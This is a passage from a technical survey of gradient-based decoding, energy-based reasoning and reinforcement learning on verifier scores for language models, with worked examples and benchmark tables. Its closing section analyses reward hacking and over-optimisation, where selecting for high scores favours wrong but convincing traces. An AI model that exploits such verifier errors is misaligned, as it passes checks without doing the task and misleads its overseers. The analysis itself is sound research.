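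Every workaround relies on an assumption about this gap. Soft tokens feed the network a weighted average of embeddings, which assumes that it responds sensibly to averages. The straight-through estimator runs the network on real tokens but calculates the derivative as if they were weighted averages. This assumes that the slope at one token predicts the effect of switching to another. Other methods move an embedding freely and round it to the nearest real one, which helps only if a better token lies nearby. All of these methods need a differentiable verifier, so they can't use unit tests, answer keys or proof checkers unless a learned model stands in for them.

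### Samplers that miss their target

Two methods from 2022, COLD decoding and MuCoLa, applied Langevin dynamics to whole texts. COLD keeps a vector of logits for each position, adjusts them all together to lower an energy that combines fluency with constraints such as required keywords, and converts the result into tokens at the end. MuCoLa adjusts embeddings instead and rounds them to real tokens as it goes. *∇-Reasoner* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) states that optimising a whole sequence this way often produces broken text or fails to converge.

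Du, Amini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Principled Gradient-Based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* that earlier gradient-based text samplers do not converge to the distributions they were meant to sample.

The example with "×" and "+" shows one way this can happen. If the base model finds the two tokens equally likely and β = 1, the tilted distribution π* gives "+" a probability of 73 per cent. With the scorer whose output is 3p² − 2p, a perfect Langevin sampler on p between 0 and 1 gives "+" only 64 per cent of the time after rounding. This is because rounding gives each token the total probability of all the mixtures nearest to it, and their scores differ from the token's.

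Gradient-informed discrete proposals avoid the problem by keeping real text at every step. The derivative estimates how much each possible replacement token would change the score, and the sampler proposes replacements with high estimates more often. A common choice is to weight a replacement with estimated change d by exp(d/2β). A Metropolis–Hastings test then accepts or rejects the proposal using the actual scores of the current and proposed texts. In the example, the estimate for "+" is −2, so the sampler proposes it only 27 per cent of the time, but the acceptance test still brings its long-run share to 73 per cent. A misleading derivative slows the sampler without changing its target distribution. Du and colleagues built samplers with the correct target and found that the resulting text was more fluent and met the constraints better.

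### ∇-Reasoner

In March 2026 Wang and colleagues brought gradients through text to mathematical reasoning. Their method, ∇-Reasoner, lowers the loss

L(y) = −log π₀(y) − λ r(y)

This is the total energy of a trace, with λ in place of 1/β. The score r comes from a learned reward model, which must share the base model's vocabulary. The method chooses one token at a time:

1. The base model completes the current text, and the method stores its logits at every position.
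2. Twenty steps of gradient descent adjust all these logits to lower L. At each step, both networks read the token with the highest logit at each position, and the straight-through estimator supplies the derivative.
3. The method draws the next token from the adjusted logits. If this is the original token, it stays.
4. If the token is different, the base model writes a fresh completion after it. The new token stays only if this completion has a higher reward than the old one.
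5. The method moves on to the next position and reuses the surviving completion. After eight completions it returns the survivor.

The derivative at each token has three parts: the base model's prediction from the preceding text, the token's effect on the probability of later tokens, and its effect on the reward. Earlier gradient methods often left out the effect on later tokens. In one example, a house bought for $80,000 rises in value by 150 per cent, and the model calculates the new value as 80,000 × 1.5. The method first replaces "×" with "+", and later corrects the total from 120,000 to 200,000.

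The method uses gradient descent to adjust the whole completion, but keeps only the first adjusted token as the next one to try. The base model writes the rest, which presumably prevents the broken text that earlier methods produced. To save computation, the method skips positions where the base model is confident or the gradient is small, which avoids 89 per cent of the optimisation.

Wang and colleagues prove that Langevin dynamics on L, started from base samples, leads to π*, the optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The theorem assumes that the networks extend from text to a continuous space and that the process converges there. But the extension is not unique, and rounding back to tokens changes the probabilities, as in the example above. Their algorithm also adds no noise, and gradient descent without noise finds only a peak of the target distribution, as Dai and Du note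 for planning problems.

The table gives accuracy in per cent for two versions of Qwen-2.5-7B. AMC is another American mathematics competition.

| Model | Method | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Majority vote of 8 | 69.8 | 49.4 | 22.5 | 20.0 |
| Base | Best-of-8 | 70.2 | 50.1 | 22.5 | 13.3 |
| Base | ∇-Reasoner | 71.0 | 51.5 | 23.3 | 15.0 |
| Instruct | Majority vote of 8 | 76.6 | 55.5 | 25.0 | 22.5 |
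| Instruct | Best-of-8 | 77.8 | 55.9 | 22.5 | 18.3 |
| Instruct | ∇-Reasoner | 80.4 | 56.8 | 26.6 | 20.0 |

∇-Reasoner beat best-of-8 in every comparison, but mostly by small margins. Its leads on MATH-500 were 4 and 13 problems out of 500, in a single run. Greedy decoding with the base model scored 43.8 on that benchmark, so best-of-8 already achieves nearly all of the gain over greedy decoding. A tree-search method came within one problem of ∇-Reasoner's 80.4. On AIME 2025, majority voting scored highest with both models, without a reward model.

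A more direct test of the gradient is how often step 4 rejects a new token. In best-of-8, the k-th sample beats all the earlier ones with probability 1/k, so on average 66 per cent of samples fail to improve on the best so far. The measured rate for three models was 66 to 67 per cent, and with ∇-Reasoner it fell to between 29 and 40 per cent. The drop is encouraging, but the comparison does not isolate the gradient. Best-of-8 draws whole new responses, while ∇-Reasoner keeps the opening of its best response so far, which probably makes improvement easier even without the gradient. A fairer control would resample the same positions without it.

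The published settings also seem to let the gradient change token probabilities only a little. AdamW moves each logit by roughly the learning rate at each step. The learning rate falls from 0.01 to 0.001 over 20 steps, so a logit shifts by about 0.1 in total. At a sampling temperature of 0.5, this changes the odds between two tokens by a factor of at most about 1.6.

Whether ∇-Reasoner saves computation depends on the measure. Wang and colleagues count model calls. They count a parallel pass over an entire text as one call, the same as generating a single token, because a graphics processor can handle all the tokens of an existing text at once but has to generate new ones in sequence. By this count, ∇-Reasoner needs up to 40 per cent fewer calls than best-of-8 or majority voting. On 83 AMC problems, however, it needed about 26 times as many arithmetic operations as best-of-8. Its estimated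 running time under ideal batching was 152 seconds, compared with 136 for best-of-8.

### Changing hidden states

Hidden states are continuous already, so one can adjust them directly and let the model write ordinary tokens from there. The output is then always real text, although the adjusted state may be unlike any that real text would produce. These methods also differ in how they use the verifier. A pathwise gradient differentiates the score itself, as ∇-Reasoner does. A score-function gradient relies on the identity

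gradient of the average of r(y) = average of r(y) × gradient of log p(y)

Here p is the distribution being adjusted, and r appears only as a weight, so any verifier will do, including a unit test. (The name comes from statistics, where "score" means the gradient of a log-probability. It has nothing to do with the verifier's score.)

LatentSeek (2025) uses a score-function gradient to adjust the final hidden vectors from which the model computes the logits of the first several tokens. The model turns these vectors into tokens and completes the text, and the verifier scores the result. LatentSeek then updates each vector using the score times the gradient of its own token's log-probability. Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *GradCuit* that this update contains no information about how the vector's token affected the rest of the solution.

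GradCuit inserts the phrase "Let's think about this problem and solve it step by step" after the problem and adds an adjustable offset to the phrase's hidden states at the middle layer. Every later token can attend to these states, so the gradient of each later token's log-probability reaches all of them. If the verifier rejects the answer, GradCuit takes one optimisation step on the offset and the model writes a new response, up to ten times.

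The verifier in these experiments is the same language model, which judges only the final answer and gives 0 for correct and −1 for incorrect. Since the method stops at the first 0, every update has a weight of −1 and makes the rejected response less likely. Each update pushes the states away from a failure without any information about which states might produce a correct answer.

Yu and colleagues tested five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on GPQA Diamond, GSM8K and MATH-500, with two answer formats. GradCuit averaged 64.5 per cent, compared with 62.1 for a majority vote over five samples, 60.8 for LatentSeek and 57.9 for a single ordinary response. It also generated fewer responses than majority voting, averaging 2.4 per problem.

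They then replaced the gradient with random directions. On three of the models, random steps in GradCuit's hidden states scored 60.6 per cent, while LatentSeek with its gradient scored 60.3. Across all five models with one answer format, ordinary responses averaged 60.5 per cent, the inserted phrase alone 62.0, random steps 64.2 and the full method 66.6. So 3.7 of the 6.1 points of improvement do not depend on the gradient. The random version still uses the verifier to decide when to stop, which lets it make several attempts.

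Even the remaining 2.4 points may not be due to the gradient's direction alone. Each random step had a total length of 0.001, whereas the optimiser used for the gradient steps moves every number in the offset by about 0.001. For the smallest model, the offset contains about 40,000 numbers, so the gradient steps were about 200 times as long as the random ones. Random steps of the same length would have been a better control.

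Chen, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Think Consistently, Reason Efficiently*, differentiate an energy over "soft thoughts", which are vectors in the base model's embedding space. A small assistant model produces a few of these vectors, a second small network assigns them an energy, and three Langevin steps move them toward lower energy before the base model starts writing. The second network is trained to separate good thought vectors from worse ones and to help the base model predict correct solutions. It is not an answer verifier, and nothing checks the answer at test time.

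With Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the energy method scored 85.3 per cent with a single response, compared with 81.0 for SoftCoT, an earlier soft-thought method without the energy. With a majority vote over ten responses, the scores were 90.5 and 90.6. The energy therefore made single responses more consistent but did not improve the majority vote. AQuA, a set of algebra questions, was an exception, since the energy method with Qwen3-8B still led by 88.2 to 80.6 per cent with ten responses.

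### When the energy falls and the answers get worse

A learned energy can fall while the answers get worse. *Reasoning as Energy Minimization over Structured Latent Trajectories* (Johansson, March 2026) reports a clear case of this. An encoder turns a problem into a vector, gradient descent adjusts a series of hidden states to lower a learned energy, and a decoder produces the answer from the last state. The energy measures how well each state fits the problem, how well neighbouring states fit each other, and how smoothly the series changes.

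One task was to find true-or-false values for five variables that satisfy a logical formula. Accuracy, which Johansson defines here as the share of clauses satisfied, was about 95 per cent when the decoder read the encoder's vector directly. After energy descent, it was about 56 per cent, even though the energy had fallen steadily. By that definition, 56 per cent is worse than guessing, because a random assignment satisfies seven out of eight three-variable clauses on average.

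The main cause was that the decoder had been trained only on the encoder's vectors, and descent moved the states into regions outside that training data. The energy function had been trained to score the series of states without any signal about whether the decoded answer was right. Across test formulas, energy and accuracy were only weakly correlated.

On a second task, evaluating arithmetic expressions, the energy was nearly flat. It varied by about 0.004 around the final state, and its correlation with the size of the error was 0.073. This result is weaker evidence against energy descent, because the system couldn't do arithmetic without descent either. Johansson proposes training the decoder on the optimised states as well, and penalising movement away from the encoder's vector, but gives no results. The experiment shows that this failure can happen, but the networks and problems were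 too small to show that it is typical.

### Training a model to descend

A better-designed system would train the energy and the decoder together, on the states that descent actually visits. Several models learn to reason by lowering an energy, and they differ mainly in what they move. IRED (2024) assigns an energy to candidate solutions and descends through a sequence of increasingly sharp energy landscapes. Energy-Based Transformers (2025) also refine a candidate prediction directly. Chen, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Reasoners*, published in November, move a hidden state z instead:

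z_new = z − α × (gradient of E(z; x))

A decoder then reads the solution from the final state. The full method also adds noise at each step and keeps z on a sphere.

During training, the decoder reads the state at each of the last few steps, and the loss compares the result with the correct solution. Backpropagation through those steps adjusts both the energy and the decoder, so lower energy comes to mean a better answer. A second loss trains the state to stop moving at correct answers and keep moving at wrong ones. At test time, the model uses the size of the gradient to decide when to stop and the energy to choose among several attempts.

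On Sudoku-Extreme, a set of difficult puzzles, a model with 1.8 million parameters solved 99.4 per cent with one attempt and 99.9 per cent with the lowest-energy result of five attempts. The best earlier single-attempt result was 97.9 per cent. The model needed as little as 1/345 of the computation to match the accuracy that one competitor reached with 128 attempts. On Maze-Hard, a shortest-path task, it led by 87.4 to 87.0 per cent with one attempt, a difference within the variation between training runs.

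Chen and colleagues also replaced the energy gradient with a freely learned update and left the rest of the training unchanged. Single-attempt accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme fell from 98.96 to 60.05 per cent. This is strong evidence that the gradient matters within their design. It doesn't show that hard Sudoku requires an energy, since the earlier model reached 97.9 per cent without one. Removing the loss for coming to rest reduced accuracy even more, to 45.32 per cent.

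Correct solutions also ended at lower energies than incorrect ones, and picking the lowest-energy attempt worked nearly as well as using the answer key to pick. For puzzles with many solutions, the training method follows several descents at once and matches them to different valid solutions. In 20 attempts at placing queens on a partly filled 10 × 10 board, the model found 92 per cent of the solutions it could have found, compared with 57.5 per cent for the best earlier method.

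This kind of energy has no separate verifier to replace. Training also takes a lot of compute because it differentiates through the gradient steps. All the tests so far use puzzles with a fixed format, and Chen and colleagues leave open whether the approach extends to language.

### Pathwise and score-function gradients compared

The choice between the two kinds of gradient affects how many samples a method needs. Suppose a response consists of 1,000 independent standard normal numbers, and the score is five times the first one. We want the gradient of the average score with respect to the means of these numbers. The pathwise gradient is 5 in the first direction and zero in the rest, for every sample. The score-function estimate is the score times the sample. It has the same average, but it adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 in each of the other 999 directions. Averaging about 1,000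 samples reduces the total noise to the size of the gradient itself.

*Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (Han, Hu and Liu, October 2026) compares the two on a real model with 105 million parameters. A continuous flow language model starts with random vectors for all positions in a text, refines them together over many steps, and converts them into tokens only at the end. Its intermediate states are already continuous, so they need no relaxation. The final conversion still blocks the gradient, and the verifiers are ordinary programs without derivatives, so Han and colleagues train a critic, a network that predicts from an intermediate state how likely the finished text is to pass. The pathwise gradient goes through the critic and one refinement step to the model's weights.

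They first measured both gradients before any reinforcement learning, on Game24, where the model must combine four numbers to make 24. They split a set of responses in half, averaged the gradient over each half, and checked whether the two averages pointed the same way. The pathwise averages agreed for sets of 256 or more responses, while the score-function averages were indistinguishable from noise even with 2,048. One large step along the pathwise gradient raised accuracy by about 4 points. A score-function step changed it by no more than about 1 point, much like a random step.

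The response count somewhat understates how many responses the pathwise method needs, because it leaves out those used to train the critic beforehand. The result also depends on the type of model. For GPT-2, which chooses one token at a time, the score-function gradient did become distinguishable from noise at 1,024 responses.

The table gives accuracy in per cent after full training. Countdown resembles Game24 but has varying targets. Knights and Knaves is a logic puzzle about characters who always lie or always tell the truth.

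| Training | Countdown | Sudoku | Knights and Knaves | Game24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 42.8 | 64.0 | 68.2 | 44.0 |
| Score-function gradient | 42.6 | 67.9 | 71.4 | 47.4 |
| Pathwise, one prediction per text | 47.4 | 64.1 | 76.5 | 51.2 |
| Pathwise, one prediction per position | 49.7 | 68.7 | 77.5 | 58.2 |

When the critic made a single prediction for the whole text, the pathwise method won on three tasks and lost on Sudoku. It won on all four when the critic also predicted the outcome from each position, which gives every position its own signal. When Han and colleagues swapped the two critics partway through training on Game24, each run moved to the accuracy level of its new critic. Both critics learned from the same kind of pass/fail verdicts, so the quality of the direction depended on how the critic was built.

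The critic also needed further training as the model changed. Without it, accuracy on Game24 fell to 0.5 per cent while the critic's predicted chance of success approached 100 per cent.

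## Training the model on verifier scores

Samplers and test-time optimisers repeat their computation on every new problem, whereas fine-tuning does most of its computation during training. Dai and Du describe this training as fitting the model directly to the combined energy. It usually uses the score-function gradient, which Han and colleagues compared with gradients through a critic. Researchers call this gradient the policy gradient when it adjusts a language model's weights.

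### The policy gradient

Write π for the model in training, which starts as a copy of the base model π₀. The weights affect how probable a trace is, but not what score it gets, so by the score-function identity the gradient of the average score is the average of r(y) × gradient of log π(y) over traces from π. The probabilities add to one whatever the weights are, so the average of the gradient of log π(y) is zero. One can therefore subtract any constant b from the score without changing the result:

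gradient of the average score = average of (r(y) − b) × gradient of log π(y)

The constant b is the baseline, usually close to the average score, and it reduces noise in the updates. If a verifier gave every trace 100 extra points, an update without a baseline would raise the probability of every trace in the batch, good or bad.

The gradient of log π(y), which is computed from the model, gives the direction in which to change the model's weights to make trace y more probable. The verifier contributes only the score r(y). The score minus a baseline multiplies the gradient, so it sets the size of each trace's update and reverses the direction when the score is below the baseline. With a baseline of 0.51, the multipliers for the toy programs A to D are −0.51, 0.49, 1.49 and 2.49. Including the KL penalty changes r(y) to r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

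### How one trace changes the others

If every trace had its own parameter, an update would change the traces outside the batch only by rescaling them. In a neural network all traces share the same weights. A small step of size η on trace y changes the log-probability of another trace y′ by about

η × (r(y) − b) × (gradient of log π(y) · gradient of log π(y′))

The dot product is large when the same changes to the weights make both traces more probable. Program E, which passes every test but has a probability of one in a million, can therefore become more probable before anyone samples it. If E shares an unusual idea with D, rewarding D makes E more probable. But if E is a one-token correction of A, as in the earlier example, penalising A also lowers the probability of most of the tokens in E.

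Sharing also works across problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained by GRPO. On AIME problems outside the training set, the trained model habitually began "Alright, I have this problem". Sixteen of its responses had 3.2 distinct openings on average, compared with 15.6 for the base model. Forcing the base model to start with "Alright" raised its accuracy from 10.0 to 13.2 per cent, about a third of the way to the trained model's 19.3.

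### Two directions of KL

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises KL(π ‖ π*), where π* is the tilted distribution. The divergence in the other direction, KL(π* ‖ π), equals a constant minus the average of log π(y) over traces from π*. Minimising it is ordinary fine-tuning on samples from π*, which rejection sampling can supply. With a pass/fail checker and β near zero, these samples are the traces that pass.

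Both directions have the same optimum when the model can represent π* exactly, but their optima can differ when it can't. Suppose a problem has two halves, and a trace solves each half by algebra or by geometry. The trace passes only if it uses the same method for both halves. The base model gives each of the four combinations a probability of 25 per cent, and β is 0.25. The model in training has to choose the method for each half independently.

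| Trace | Target π* | Smallest KL(π* ‖ π) | Smallest KL(π ‖ π*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra twice | 49% | 25% | 96% |
| Geometry twice | 49% | 25% | 0.05% |
| Mixed (fails) | 2% | 50% | 4% |

KL(π* ‖ π) heavily penalises a model that misses something the target produces, so the best fit keeps both solutions and fails half the time. KL(π ‖ π*) heavily penalises a model that produces something the target rarely does, so the best fit nearly always passes but drops one solution. An equally good fit drops algebra instead. In this example, the best fit drops a solution only when β is below 0.5. A real language model conditions on its earlier tokens and would handle this case easily, but Dymetman argues that any misfit between model and target, combined with a small β, pushes training towards a few valid outputs.

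Maximising expected reward can also reduce diversity, even without misfit. Suppose a problem has two correct solutions, with probabilities of 30 and 10 per cent, and one wrong trace with the remaining 60 per cent. Each has its own logit, and we follow the exact gradient of the pass rate with no KL penalty. The more likely solution's logit initially rises three times as fast as the other's, because that solution is three times as likely. By the time 99 per cent of samples pass, the ratio between the two solutions' probabilities has grown from 3 to about 24. Exact tilting would have kept it at 3. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that maximising expected reward creates the pressure to collapse, which a KL penalty only opposes. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds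 in a theoretical model that diversity keeps falling without a KL penalty, and that adding one preserves some diversity but lowers training accuracy.

The first step of fine-tuning on passing traces is closer to reinforcement learning than the table suggests. Let P be the current model's pass rate on a problem. Wang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL*, use the identity

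average of the gradient of log π(y) over passing traces = gradient of log P

For a pass/fail score, the policy gradient on a problem is the gradient of P, the probability that the model's trace passes. This equals P times the gradient of log P, which is the initial gradient for fine-tuning on passing traces. Both methods therefore start in the same direction on any one problem, but fine-tuning gives relatively more weight to hard problems, where P is small. The methods diverge later if fine-tuning keeps using the base model's traces while reinforcement learning samples new ones from the updated model.

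Two experiments reversed the direction of the KL penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, π₀. This choice is separate from the direction of the KL to π*. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that the model produced one style of solution with the usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π₀), and several with KL(π₀ ‖ π). However, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports better mathematics results with the usual direction on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Its explanation is that KL(π₀ ‖ π) kept the model more random than was useful. Both findings can hold because preserving variety and raising single-attempt accuracy are different goals.

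### Matching the whole distribution

Another family of methods aims at π* by name. At the optimum, r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) equals β log Z for every trace. Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which learn to produce objects in proportion to a reward, turn this into a loss called trajectory balance:

L(y) = ( log Z + log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − r(y)/β )²

For program D at β = 1, the three terms are 0.82, 2.18 and −3, which add to zero. If the loss is zero for every trace, the model is exactly π*. However, Z is unknown.

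*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trained a small network to predict log Z from the problem. When *GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaced that network's output with random numbers, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 36.2 per cent, compared with 35.6 per cent with the learned values.

The policy gradient explains why this can happen. For traces sampled from the current model, the gradient of L is the average of 2( log Z + log(π/π₀) − r/β ) × gradient of log π. The gradient of log π averages to zero over these traces, so log Z is only a baseline. The other terms give the KL-penalised policy gradient times a constant. Zhu and colleagues prove this equivalence, and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) concludes that FlowRL can still lose solutions because it minimises KL(π ‖ π*) like the other methods.

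GFlowRL drops the network and instead averages the values of log Z implied by each trace in a group, r/β − log(π/π₀). FlowBalance, from September 2026, also uses one estimate per group, and adds the token scores from a copy of the model that sees extra information. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on six mathematics benchmarks for the first two rows and a different five for the last two.

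| Model | Run by | GRPO | FlowRL | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Liu and colleagues | 32.5 | 35.6 | 40.9 (GFlowRL) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Zhu and colleagues | 38.3 | 48.4 | – |
| Qwen3-4B | Huang and colleagues | 62.3 | 63.2 | 64.3 (FlowBalance) |
| Qwen3-8B | Huang and colleagues | 65.5 | 65.9 | 67.6 (FlowBalance) |

FlowRL's lead over GRPO shrinks from 10 points to less than 1 in Huang and colleagues' comparison, which averaged five seeds. The early baselines may have been weak. In the 32B experiment, for example, GRPO lowered accuracy on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, from 27.0 to 19.0 per cent. FlowBalance's lead partly reflects extra information, because its scoring copy has access to reference solutions and GRPO doesn't.

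It is also doubtful that these gains come from matching π*. FlowRL and GFlowRL divide the log-ratio by the length of the trace to keep gradients stable. For a trace of 1,000 tokens, this is equivalent to dividing the temperature by 1,000, which makes the target so sharp that training presumably stops far short of it. When Liu and colleagues varied the temperature by a factor of ten, average accuracy stayed between 37.2 and 38.2 per cent. Other details had larger effects. Removing the limit on outlying residuals lowered GFlowRL's performance by 3.9 points, and removing the correction for out-of-date samples lowered FlowRL's by 8.9.

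The evidence on diversity is more consistent. On a scale from 1 to 5, a language model rated the diversity of GRPO's solutions 1.2, FlowRL's 2.6 and GFlowRL's 3.9. For FlowBalance, two correct solutions to the same AIME problem used different strategies 22 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for GRPO. Language models made all these judgements, and the FlowBalance figure comes from a single training seed.

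### Groups without signal

GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one of eight traces passes, that trace gets a weight of 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. When all eight get the same verdict, every centred score is zero, so the group gives no signal.

Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, write the update for a group with pass fraction ρ as

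√(ρ(1 − ρ)) × (average gradient of passing traces − average gradient of failing traces)

where each gradient is that of log π(y). The factor is 0.5 when half the group passes and 0.33 when one in eight does. A group that always passes has little left to teach, but a group that always fails is a problem the model most needs to learn.

One response is to change the sample weights, as Heckel and colleagues do by dividing the centred scores by ρ. Failures then always get −1, even when the whole group fails. On a task that combines given numbers to reach a target, this weighting raised Qwen2.5-3B from about 2.5 per cent to about 80 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for GRPO. It made no notable difference with models that already solved 30 to 40 per cent of problems after fine-tuning. A uniform −1 also only pushes the model away from the sampled failures, and the model's shared parameters determine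 which other outputs become more likely.

Scoring individual steps can separate traces that all fail in the end. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used exact solvers to score every move in three puzzles. A move gets 1 if the solver selects it, 0 if it is legal but not selected, and −1 if it is illegal. The model generates four moves from the same position, training compares their scores, and the game continues with one of the highest-scoring moves. If all four scores are equal, the group still contributes nothing to training.

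| Training of Qwen3-4B | Sudoku | Sokoban | Minesweeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.2 |
| GRPO, final outcome only | 29.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| VinePPO, values from rollouts | 0.0 | 6.8 | 3.0 |
| Scores for each move | 80.6 | 28.4 | 32.6 |

These are percentages of games solved. VinePPO estimates the value of a position from three completions, so its failure on Sudoku is to be expected when nearly every completion fails. The comparison doesn't control for total computation, and choosing the best of four moves during training also leads the model to better positions. Most reasoning problems have no exact solver, so the result is closer to an upper limit on what step scores can do.

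Another option, when a correct solution is already available, is to give the model part of it. When all eight traces fail, Wang and colleagues show the model the beginning of a reference solution and let it write the rest. Successful completions replace some of the failed traces. If no completion succeeds, they use the reference solution itself. A longer beginning makes success more likely, but more of the resulting trace is then text that the model would not have written.

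They quantify this trade-off. Let d be the chance that the model finds a correct ending different from the reference's, and S the surprisal (negative log-probability) of the reference's remaining text. The distance from the model's own correct traces falls by d × S, to within 1/e (about 0.37) nats. Late in one training run, beginnings that left a quarter of the reference's surprisal led to success 44 per cent of the time, and those that left half did so 24 per cent of the time. Measured by d × S, the beginnings that left half were still better.

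On 150 competition problems with 12 attempts each, the method solved 67.3 per cent with Qwen3-4B and 70.0 per cent with Qwen3-8B, compared with 64.0 and 62.7 per cent for GRPO. A competing method that also uses prefixes came within one problem of these results on the smaller model and four on the larger. When the reference was inserted directly, the smaller model solved only 56.7 per cent, less than with ordinary GRPO. Giving a failed group a correct trace restores the signal, but the model may learn little from a trace that is too different from its own.

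### Does training only sharpen the base model?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. Trained models scored higher than their base models at k = 1, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark with tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128. Six training algorithms gave similar results.

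Lucky guesses could inflate such figures, so Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand. The base model produced at least one sound derivation for 24 of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it solved, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. The trained model's solutions were also reasonably probable under the base model. They concluded that training makes existing solutions more frequent and adds no new kinds of reasoning. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions did extend what the model could solve.

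Exact sharpening by a verifier could not make the curves cross, although people often summarise this result as "reinforcement learning only sharpens". Tilting multiplies the odds of passing by exp(1/β) on every problem, so the chance that at least one of k samples passes can only rise. Settling on one correct solution wouldn't lower that chance either. The trained model must therefore have become worse at some problems. For example, suppose training raises the pass rate on one problem from 10 to 90 per cent and lowers it on another from 5 to 0.1 per cent. Average accuracy rises from 7.5 to 45 per cent, but pass@128 falls from almost 100 to 56 per cent. The crossing is evidence that training has side effects, probably through shared weights.

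*What RL Brings to Reasoning* offers a way to keep the gain and avoid some of the loss. Its decoder compares the two models' most probable next tokens at every position. Where they differ, it takes the trained model's token, and elsewhere it samples from the base model. Only about 4 per cent of tokens came from the trained model, but accuracy on 120 AIME problems was 18.4 per cent, compared with 19.3 for the trained model. With 256 attempts the mixture solved 67.5 per cent of the problems and the trained model 61.4. So the trained model had lost solutions that the base model's wording still reached, and that loss isn't a necessary price of the higher accuracy. (The decoder runs both models at every step, so the comparison is not at equal computation.)

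This result doesn't settle whether the trained model's solutions are new, because small changes at each token can add up to an enormous change in the probability of a whole trace. Responses from the mixture averaged 6,217 tokens, of which about 250 were borrowed choices. If the base model gave each of those 250 tokens a probability of 20 per cent, making them all certain would multiply the probability of the trace by more than 10¹⁷⁰.

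### One reweighting and many rounds

Repeating an exact reweighting only lowers β. Repeated training can do more because each round samples from a changed model, and because the model uses the same weights for every problem, so what it learns on one affects the others.

Suppose every problem consists of independent steps that use the same skill, and the base model gets each step right half the time. It solves a forty-step problem about once in 10¹² attempts, so a group of eight attempts practically never contains a success. It solves two-step problems 25 per cent of the time, and 90 per cent of groups contain both passes and failures. If training on two-step problems raises the accuracy of each step to 90 per cent, the model solves forty-step problems 1.5 per cent of the time. With 1,024 attempts, it is almost certain to succeed at least once, although no verifier rewarded a forty-step solution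 during training.

Whether that counts as sharpening depends on whether we look at single steps or complete solutions. Every step was already common in the base model, but the complete solution was out of reach at any realistic number of samples. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues on similar grounds that training can produce new complete solutions, with theory and experiments in which training on solvable sub-tasks builds longer solutions that the base model lacked. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar case for ordering the training problems. It also proposes a reasonable test, which is whether the trained model can solve problems that the base model fails with the same large number of samples.

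The models that Yue and colleagues tested had also gone through many rounds of training, so rounds alone aren't enough. As the curriculum paper points out, standard training gets no signal from problems at the edge of the model's ability. The replies describe a different training regime, in which easier problems supply the mixed groups that the hard ones can't, so they don't refute the 2025 measurements. How far this regime can extend the model's ability depends on how much the skills overlap, and real reasoning steps are neither independent nor all alike.

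## What errors in the verifier do

Sampling from the tilted distribution π* and training towards it both favour traces with high scores. If the verifier gives high scores to some incorrect traces, even an exact sample from π* can be a wrong answer, and a sampler that matches π* more closely can make the results worse.

Suppose a base model solves a problem 40 per cent of the time. A learned scorer gives right traces a 1 and wrong traces a 0, except that one trace in a thousand is wrong but unusually convincing and gets a 2. This scorer still ranks a random right trace above a random wrong one 99.8 per cent of the time. Best-of-n returns a right trace only if the batch contains at least one right trace and no convincing wrong one, which has probability 0.999ⁿ − 0.599ⁿ.

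| Samples, best-of-n | Right | Temperature, exact π* | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | β = 1 | 64% |
| 12 | 99% | β = 0.31 | 89% |
| 100 | 90% | β = 0.2 | 72% |
| 1,000 | 37% | β = 0.1 | 2% |

Best-of-n with 1,000 samples does worse than a single sample. Researchers call this reward hacking or over-optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the regime where raising the measured reward lowers the true reward.

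### Quality plus error

A trace's score r is the sum of its true quality q and the verifier's error e, so selecting for high r favors both high q and high e. If q and e are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, the highest-scoring of 100 traces has an average score of 3.55, with quality and error each contributing about 1.77. A perfect verifier would select a trace with a quality of 2.51 on average. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2, the average winning score rises to 5.6, but only 1.1 of that is quality. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

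In this normal case, noise wastes some of the sampling effort, but quality still rises with every extra sample. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that quality accounts for a fixed share of the score's rise, equal to the variance of q divided by the combined variance of q and e.

Tilting is even less sensitive to independent errors. Since exp((q + e)/β) equals exp(q/β) × exp(e/β), π* reweights quality exactly as it would with a perfect verifier at the same β, provided that Z is finite. The errors only add divergence from the base model. With both standard deviations at 1 and β = 0.5, the average quality is 2 with or without the errors, but they raise the divergence from 2 nats to 4.

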